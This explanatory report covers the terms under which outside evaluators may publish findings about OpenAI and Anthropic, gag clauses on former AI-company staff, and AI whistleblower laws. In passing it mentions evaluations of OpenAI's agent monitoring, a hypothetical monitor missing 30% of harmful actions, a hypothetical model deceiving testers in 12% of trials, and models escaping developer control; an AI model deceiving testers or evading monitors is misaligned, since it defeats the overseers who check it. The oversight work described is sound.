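During the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which the company could redact sensitive information. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything. The Hugging Face investigation involved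 the same company and evaluators at about the same time, so the difference came from what the parties had negotiated for each project.

### The September promises and the October contracts

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do this too, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". An evaluator who sees everything may still need permission to publish it, so access alone doesn't make them independent.

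On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking control over what outside evaluators published. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new firms, while OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information. OpenAI also said evaluators could disclose major redactions, but nine days later METR and Redwood revealed that this had not been true of the summer test of its monitoring system. Companies also feared that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

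Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six employees may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

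METR may also describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. This matches what the company had told Reuters.

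Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR, except about model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. The commercial reason is plausible, since a rival could gain a great deal from a new design. But the design can also determine how much of a model's reasoning appears in its chain of thought, the subject of Balesni's proposal. METR can still test whether the chain of thought is informative, but it may be unable to learn or publish which design feature makes it less so.

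### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a report from a separate project that began before the October agreement. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Under this project's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR explains in its introduction, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it published its overall conclusions freely but that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table lists the important evidence and whether METR could discuss it. METR warned that the public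 would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these reasons contributed to the redactions, and the same is true of the capability research that Anthropic prefers not to publish.

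Redaction suits this case better than it first appears, because the public mainly needs to know how fast the company is moving, while a rival developer would want to know how it does so. But a forecast of the next year also depends on what is causing that speed, and thezvi complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't find out whether they would have interpreted it differently.

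### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work from within the company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said public reports from the assessors could give people "a clearer view" of how AI companies manage risks.

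Transluce, a non-profit, agreed to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

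Under a stricter limit in its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one of them. If the worst behaviour appears in such a model, the public report can't describe it. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can put pressure on the company but doesn't replace checks by outside scientists.

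Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rules out redactions requested only to protect OpenAI's reputation, but an unfavourable finding will often contain confidential information too.

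Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out an employee's account if no document supports it.

OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must inform the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under these rules, Korbak would have known whom he could talk to. But an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly now has to let the company know, weeks after it dismissed three people over their handling of information.

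METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

Critics compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the quoted grounds come from Apollo's own announcement. The three dismissed researchers also saw the programme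 as a retreat from the promise.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for a statement about something they learned informally.

### Comparing three contract designs

Confidentiality agreements between developers and outside evaluators take three basic forms, which are sometimes combined. An agreement may require the evaluator to get the developer's approval for the text, allow the developer only to redact secrets, or allow those redactions but leave the evaluator free to disclose that they were made.

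| Evaluation | What the developer could do to the public text | Could evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5 | Approve or refuse the whole post | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
| METR on four companies, early 2026 | Approve or refuse non-public evidence | Yes |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Not independently |
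| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face hack, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Yes |
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Yes |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redact limited categories | Yes, and dispute them |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information | It can explain their effect |
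| Transluce inside OpenAI | Request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Yes, if they affect its conclusions |

An evaluator might discover that a company's monitoring system misses 30% of harmful actions because it reads only part of each log. If the company must approve the text, it can delay the report until the evaluator softens the language or gives up. If no report appears, readers may never learn that there was an evaluation.

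If the company can only redact secrets, it could remove the explanation, which might help an attacker, but it can't demand a gentler tone. If the contract lets it redact anything non-public, it could also remove the 30% figure, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. How the contract defines a secret therefore matters as much as whether the company has to approve the text. Anthropic's October agreement with METR is stronger than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation mainly because it limits redactions to a short list.

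If the evaluator can disclose redactions, it can tell readers that the company removed an error rate on which the conclusion depends. Readers still don't know the number, but they know what to ask for, and the company has to defend the cut in public. Disclosing redactions reveals very little confidential information. The main exception is when naming the subject of a redaction would reveal the secret, which METR said was true of some cuts in its November report.

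Requiring a company's approval before publication makes most sense when a flaw is dangerous and the company needs time to repair it, but even then a deadline would be better. OpenAI asks independent security researchers to keep flaws confidential until it authorises their release, and in return promises not to sue them for good-faith research. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, as it stood in 2023, OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days. Project Zero's 90-day deadline expires whether or not the software maker agrees to publication.

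Under any of these contracts, evaluators still depend on companies to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions, but changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, although the company had no right to demand this. A small number of redactions, like the NSA's low refusal rate, may partly reflect what authors had already decided not to write.

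One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that US transport investigators have after a crash, with a law to compel companies that refused. Investigators with that power would not need to stay on good terms with a company to be allowed to investigate it again.

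## What binds former employees of AI companies

Contracts that former employees signed on joining or leaving a company can restrict what they publish for years, and sometimes for life. Unlike outside evaluators who hope to visit again, former employees usually don't need to stay on good terms with the company. The contracts work without anyone at the company reading a manuscript. Former employees decide for themselves what they may publish, and if the company disagrees, it can sue them or, in some cases, withhold money.

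### Obligations that outlast the job

Employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it still applies after they leave. Some companies define confidential information very broadly. Fortune (2016) reported that a Google product manager had sued the company in California over an agreement that all its employees had to sign. According to the lawsuit, the agreement essentially barred them from saying anything about Google, even to each other.

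Trade-secret law applies even to someone who has signed nothing. In California and England, information is a trade secret if its secrecy gives it commercial value and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A court can order a former employee not to disclose a trade secret, or to pay damages if she does. Publication ends the secrecy for good, so a company that hears about a planned essay has a strong reason to go to court before it appears.

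Depending on its wording, a non-disparagement clause can prohibit even true statements based entirely on public facts, although truth is a defence to defamation.

A company can use equity to pressure former employees without going to court. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest (become the employee's own) over several years. If the company is private, employees may be able to sell them only when it arranges a sale. A contract that lets the company cancel vested equity or exclude former employees from sales can therefore cost them a large part of their past pay.

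| Restraint | What it covers | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Non-public information from the job | Sue for damages or for an order against publication |
| Trade-secret law | Secret information with commercial value | The same, even without a contract |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, including criticism based on public facts | Sue for breach of contract |
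| Condition on equity | Whatever the attached agreement forbids | Cancel the equity or block its sale |

A former CIA officer has to submit manuscripts for review for life, but the agency eventually tells him which passages to remove. The terms reported at OpenAI and Google DeepMind include no such procedure, so a former researcher has to guess what the company would object to. She has good reason to be cautious. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that a blog post will cost her $2 million, her expected loss is $20,000, and the post probably earns her nothing.

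### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI combined several of these restraints in the agreement it asked departing employees to sign. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post co-written by Adam Scholl, dates the practice to at least 2017 and quotes the main terms. Employees who signed promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" and to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". Anyone who broke either promise would owe OpenAI all the damages it might incur, with no upper limit.

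The journalist Kelsey Piper, who obtained the agreement and wrote about it for Vox in May 2024, said that even acknowledging that it existed violated its terms. She wrote, in a passage reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, that employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from mentioning it, which made its ban on criticism harder to detect. Anyone who noticed that former staff rarely criticised the company could reasonably have concluded that they had few complaints. Former staff also could not tell new recruits what the company would require them to sign when they left.

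People disagreed about how much the agreement prohibited. The forum post first described it as forbidding anything that might damage OpenAI's finances, which could include advocating regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this interpretation was too broad. He argued that the clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships with suppliers, investors and others was meant only to stop people from stealing its business. The post later included his objection and said he might be right. A cautious signatory without a lawyer would still have had to allow for the broader interpretation.

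### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, and refused to sign. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, quotes his explanation: "I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future." He added that he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

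He expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News organisations valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. If these figures are right, the family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 left without it.

His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI. But he pointed out that he was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he could not necessarily support his criticism with what he had seen there.

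Kokotajlo described his decision in a forum comment on 11 May, and Piper published her investigation six days later. She later said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of publication. The day after publication, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the agreements and said he had not known they contained such a provision. According to AIWI, Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the provision and approved it.

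OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from the standard agreement and to release people from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

If OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, former employees were pressured only by the threat that it would. That threat could pressure hundreds of people without the company ever having to defend it in court, and it failed when one person refused and publicly described the choice.

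Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, as Sam McCandlish of the company acknowledged in July 2024. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, would not enforce those already signed, and would let signatories say that they had signed. One start-up founder commented that the severance templates he had received from an investor and a law firm both contained a non-disparagement clause and required the agreement to be kept confidential. The clauses may therefore have been copied from a standard form with little thought, but a form designed for ordinary dismissals has wider effects when the employee knows about dangers to the public.

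Lawfare, a legal publication that AIWI quotes, wrote that OpenAI's promises "did not change the underlying legal reality" that had let the company propose the agreements. Another AI company could still offer similar terms.

### What former staff reported about their release

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists former staff and estimates that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported a release when it was written. It asks anyone who is free to criticise the company to say so, on the grounds that each such statement would make other people's silence more informative.

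A former employee's silence is stronger evidence of a restriction when more of those who are free to criticise the company say so. Suppose 60 of 100 former employees are free to criticise it and 40 are not. If half of the 60 announce that they are free, 70 people stay silent, and 57% of them are restricted. If only three announce it, the figure is 41%, barely above the 40% that an outsider would have assumed anyway. Five announcements from a possible 500 people are therefore very weak evidence about the rest.

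Some former employees stayed silent because a release from a non-disparagement agreement did not always let them mention the agreement. One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from his and wanted to say so publicly, but he realized he still wasn't allowed to acknowledge that the agreement existed. He asked the company's human resources department for permission to mention it, and received it.

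The wording of the emails also varied. In some, OpenAI said it was "releasing" recipients from the non-disparagement clause and from a clause against soliciting its staff or customers. In others, it said it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves the contract in place.

Piper was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had released most people. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the reversal later told her they had been released, as did many others. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she had heard from nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email. She thought most people would have seen no reason to announce their release. Her contacts' accounts are better evidence than the five public reports, because they could tell her privately what the agreement might have stopped them from saying in public.

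### How far the clause affected what people said

Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed, because a ban on it seemed absurd. Lawyers later told her that the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable. She had also sold her equity the year before, to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and was fairly sure she had never considered that OpenAI could take it back.

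She did think having signed probably had some effect. She wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI companies would trust METR with confidential information. This concern would restrain a careful person even if no court would enforce the clause, and it matters most to people whose work depends on access to companies.

Barnes thought other pressures did more to discourage criticism. Criticism of anything a person saw inside a company can breach a confidentiality agreement, so on her account a non-disparagement clause makes a difference only when the criticism relies on public information. Companies also have informal power over critics. A company can lose some interest in joint research, enforce its rules more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Many researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

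If she is right, removing non-disparagement clauses would lead to less new criticism than the controversy suggested. But this is one person's recollection, and she had already sold her shares and had an influential job. A less established researcher with most of her savings in OpenAI equity might have felt more pressure. People who held back criticism because of the agreement would also have been the least likely to discuss it publicly.

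The forum post's main concern was former employees who went on to work in AI policy or test AI models, where the public expects them to judge their former employer honestly. Another commenter, a former signatory who still had a financial interest in OpenAI, replied that people in such jobs already avoid publicly attacking individual companies, so the clause might add little. Later in the exchange he called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued such agreements so widely. Others pointed out that an evaluator's silence looks the same whether it comes from professional caution, a contract or a good opinion of the company. Disclosing the contract could remove some of this doubt, but OpenAI's agreement forbade it.

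### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in London in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, resigned over Google's military contracts. Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that she objected to the company's classified AI agreement with the Pentagon and to Project Nimbus, which supplies cloud and AI services to Israel.

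Both contracts were already public knowledge, so a confidentiality agreement would not have prevented her from condemning them, but the non-disparagement clause could. She criticised the company anyway, though she told the BBC on 21 October, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life," according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

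On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month for similar reasons, posted on X the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation. He had formally complained about this in September, while still employed, and said that nothing had changed. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quoted another post, in which Kirsch said the contracts made staff afraid to discuss AI safety and the use of AI in war.

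Liguori's interview led current staff in Britain to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. The Washington Post reviewed a contract in which the clause had no expiry date, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026). Dozens of employees discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984".

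Staff who first learned of the clause during the controversy can't have censored themselves because of it earlier. The controversy may have made the clause more of a deterrent for them, at least until the company responded. Kirsch already knew about the clause and still spoke after he left. Employees who stay silent because of it are harder to find, and the two who spoke to the Post did so anonymously.

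On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new employees so that the clause applies only while they work there.

Existing contracts did not change. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported that current employees told the Post they wanted Google to remove the clause from those contracts too. As of early November, Google had not said whether it would.

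Deleting the clause would protect former employees better than a promise not to enforce it, because the clause is meant to last for life and Google's managers and policies could change several times in forty years. A former employee who faced a claim in 2040 could argue that she had relied on the 2026 promise, and an English court might accept this. But she would have to find evidence of an internal message and pay a lawyer to present it. She would not face that claim if Google had deleted the clause.

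One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable even now, and so concluded that its purpose must be to intimidate people. It could also be an old standard term that nobody reconsidered. That would explain why Google removed it so readily for new employees, but it makes it harder to see why the company would keep it in older contracts.

Google said it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and that staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels. Spider's Web fairly noted in the company's defence that criticising an employer does not make someone impartial, and that an employee may misjudge a risk or lack the commercial context. These are reasons for the public to hear the company's reply, but they do not justify a lifelong ban on the criticism.

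### Limits on enforcement in California and England

Courts in both places limit what a company can enforce, even when no whistleblower law applies.

California voids most contracts that stop people from practising their profession, so a former employee can usually join a rival and use her general skills there. A company can't avoid this rule by calling all her knowledge confidential. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeal court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a financial trader from working in his field. Trade-secret law still applied to him, as it would to an AI researcher who took an unpublished training method to a new employer.

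California also has a law against lawsuits meant to silence people on public issues. A former employee sued over an essay on AI safety could ask the court to dismiss the claim early. The company would have to show that it would probably win, and if it couldn't, it would normally have to pay her legal costs. The law protects her less if she signed a clear and valid promise not to criticise the company, because her signature may be enough to show that the company would probably win.

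A court can also refuse to enforce a contract that is grossly one-sided and that the weaker party had little choice but to accept. A threat to cancel an employee's shares could matter to that decision. If she already owned them outright, letting her keep them would give her little in return for a new promise of lifelong silence. A company would argue that its earlier documents gave it the right to cancel the shares. OpenAI dropped the threat before any court ruled on it.

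English courts distinguish between an employee's general skill and the employer's trade secrets. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a former sales manager set up a rival business selling chickens from refrigerated vans, using what he remembered of his employer's customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal found he had done nothing wrong. Without a specific contract term, his duty of confidentiality after leaving covered trade secrets and similarly sensitive information, but not everything he had been expected to keep confidential while employed. Later judges have disagreed about how far a written term can extend that duty.

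English courts also refuse to enforce a restraint on someone's work that is wider than the employer reasonably needs. A ban on criticism might not count as a restraint on work, so a former researcher could not be sure of defeating it on this ground. Someone whose new job was to assess AI companies would have a stronger argument.

The public interest can also outweigh confidentiality. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former technicians gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of their employer's breath-testing machines, which police used to identify drunk drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because inaccurate results could lead to wrongful convictions. An unpublished test showing that an AI product endangers its users would closely parallel this case, more so than a test of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

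An English court can block publication before a trial only if the company is likely to win, with some exceptions. The House of Lords applied this rule in *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004) when it lifted an order that had stopped a newspaper from using documents taken by a company's former financial controller. But a signed agreement can strengthen the company's case considerably. In 2018 the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the *Daily Telegraph* from reporting allegations of misconduct covered by settlement agreements, partly because the people who signed had received independent legal advice. Someone who accepted a clause among the standard papers for a new job would be better placed to challenge it.

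Former employees benefit from these limits only if they can afford to go to court, so some may obey an unenforceable clause for the rest of their lives.

### A former researcher's essay

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company and writes an essay arguing that the company releases models before testing them properly. She signed a confidentiality agreement and a lifelong non-disparagement clause, and still owns vested equity. The essay has four parts. The first explains how to find faults in a large training run by repeating part of it on a small model. The second criticises the company's published safety policy. The third reports that an unreleased model deceived its testers in 12% of trials, and the fourth describes an unpublished change to the model's design that she thinks caused the deception.

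| Part of the essay | Duty most likely to apply | Probable position | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill in finding training faults | None | She can publish it | Whether it includes settings or methods specific to the company |
| Criticism of the published policy | Non-disparagement clause | The clause may forbid it | Whether a court would enforce the clause |
| Unreleased test result | Confidentiality agreement, and possibly the non-disparagement clause | Publishing it is probably a breach | Whether the public interest or whistleblower law protects it |
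| Unpublished design change | Confidentiality agreement and trade-secret law | She should leave it out | Whether others already know it |

The first part becomes risky if she gives an example from her old job. Suggesting a repeat of the run on a smaller model is ordinary advice, but the exact model size at which the company first saw faults may be a secret that it spent millions of dollars to learn.

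A former employee's criticism of a company policy is safe under the confidentiality agreement as long as it relies on the published policy. If she adds that managers ignored the policy last spring, she is using something she saw at work, and both restraints may apply. Readers would probably find the criticism more convincing with that detail, but including it is riskier for her.

The test result is the hardest part to judge. The 12% figure is not public, so the confidentiality agreement almost certainly covers it. It is less clearly a trade secret, because a rival may gain little from knowing that someone else's model failed a test. The figure is also the best evidence for her argument. Replacing it with "I have seen results that worry me" would give readers less to check and still reveal that such results exist.

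She loses the least by leaving out the design change, since most readers don't need it to understand the danger. But other developers might need it, because they could be about to make the same change. She could point them to a published paper on a similar design, if there is one, without saying that her former employer uses such a design.

A former employee who holds equity faces a risk even if she would win in court. If the company controls when she can sell, it might exclude her from the next sale, and she would have to decide whether to sue. Before publishing, she should check what her equity documents allow the company to do and what her confidentiality agreement forbids.

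She could also send the essay to the company and ask for written permission. The OpenAI employee who wanted to mention his old agreement did something similar and got a clear answer, but he was asking about one fact that was already in the news. Her request would alert the company to an essay it might want to stop, and the company might object to the whole text or never reply. She could reduce that risk by asking only about the test result and the design change, after her own lawyer had read the rest.

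## Whistleblower laws that override confidentiality agreements

Whistleblower laws usually let employees report their employer's lawbreaking to the authorities even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement, and forbid the employer to punish them for it. These laws help AI researchers less than staff in older industries, because much of what worries the researchers doesn't break the law.

### The gap behind the Right to Warn letter

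In June 2024, less than three weeks after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because such protections "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Six people signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name.

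*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates a gap in whistleblower protection with an imaginary company. The company's tests show that a new model, after some jailbreaking, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. This may not break any law, so an employee fired for confidentially telling a government agency might have had no legal remedy under the laws in force when the paper was written.

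Legislators can close this gap by protecting employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. They can also make it illegal to manage such dangers badly, so that reporting one also means reporting a violation.

### The four requests

The signatories wanted companies to act without waiting for legislators. They asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. It would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
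2. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Until an adequate anonymous process existed, staff would remain free to go to the public.

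The third and fourth principles depend on the difference between trade secrets and other confidential information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, defines trade secrets and other intellectual property as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. This leaves out much confidential information, such as internal discussions. If managers say privately that they don't care whether a system treats people fairly, an employee who repeats this gives competitors nothing they could use. She would still break a typical confidentiality agreement, but the third principle would let her publish it.

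OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said it would keep engaging with governments and civil society, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. This response did not commit it to any of the four principles.

### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only when they report violations of law. In September 2025 the state added *SB 53*, which applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Outsiders can't always tell which companies qualify, and in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

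The new protection for reporting dangers covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI says this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. The protection excludes contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis. The definition does not mention former employees, so a court may have to decide whether it covers someone who first reports a danger after leaving.

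These employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if it results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The danger in Bullock and Arnold's example would not qualify, because tens of millions of dollars is too little damage and an attack of any scale doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out.

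The employee might still be protected for reporting what the company said about the danger. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids those with annual revenue above $500 million to mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Any employee may report such a violation to the authorities under the general whistleblower law. The false account of the tests could therefore be reportable if it concerned catastrophic risk or such a developer's compliance with its framework, even though the danger itself is not reportable.

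Under California's new AI law, covered employees can report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even if the danger is imminent.

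An employee who alleges retaliation has to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This division of the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and gave another reason, which she denies.

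The prospect of a lawsuit deters retaliation more than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year.

### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, with no threshold for deaths or damage.

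They could report violations of federal law related to AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would have a good case, because her company knew about the danger and released weak safeguards. She could report it to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act. If the company punished her, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay.

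Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond", because those words would require an employee to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. The company could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They also found that the bill leaves out outside evaluators who partner with a developer without an employment or consulting contract.

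The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an earlier US law, shows how much the definition of an employee can matter. Congress passed it after the Enron scandal, partly to protect people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

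Under the proposed act, no contract could waive an employee's rights. But a company could still ask staff to sign a clause that appears to waive them, and people who don't know the clause is void may obey it. Gitau and colleagues would therefore also forbid companies from discouraging reports.

The bill had not become law as of 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the bill has had support from both parties.

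A House package could also affect California's rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that it would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal ones. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower sections survived.

### The EU directive and the AI Act

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers people who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors, job applicants, and former employees. The directive also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation.

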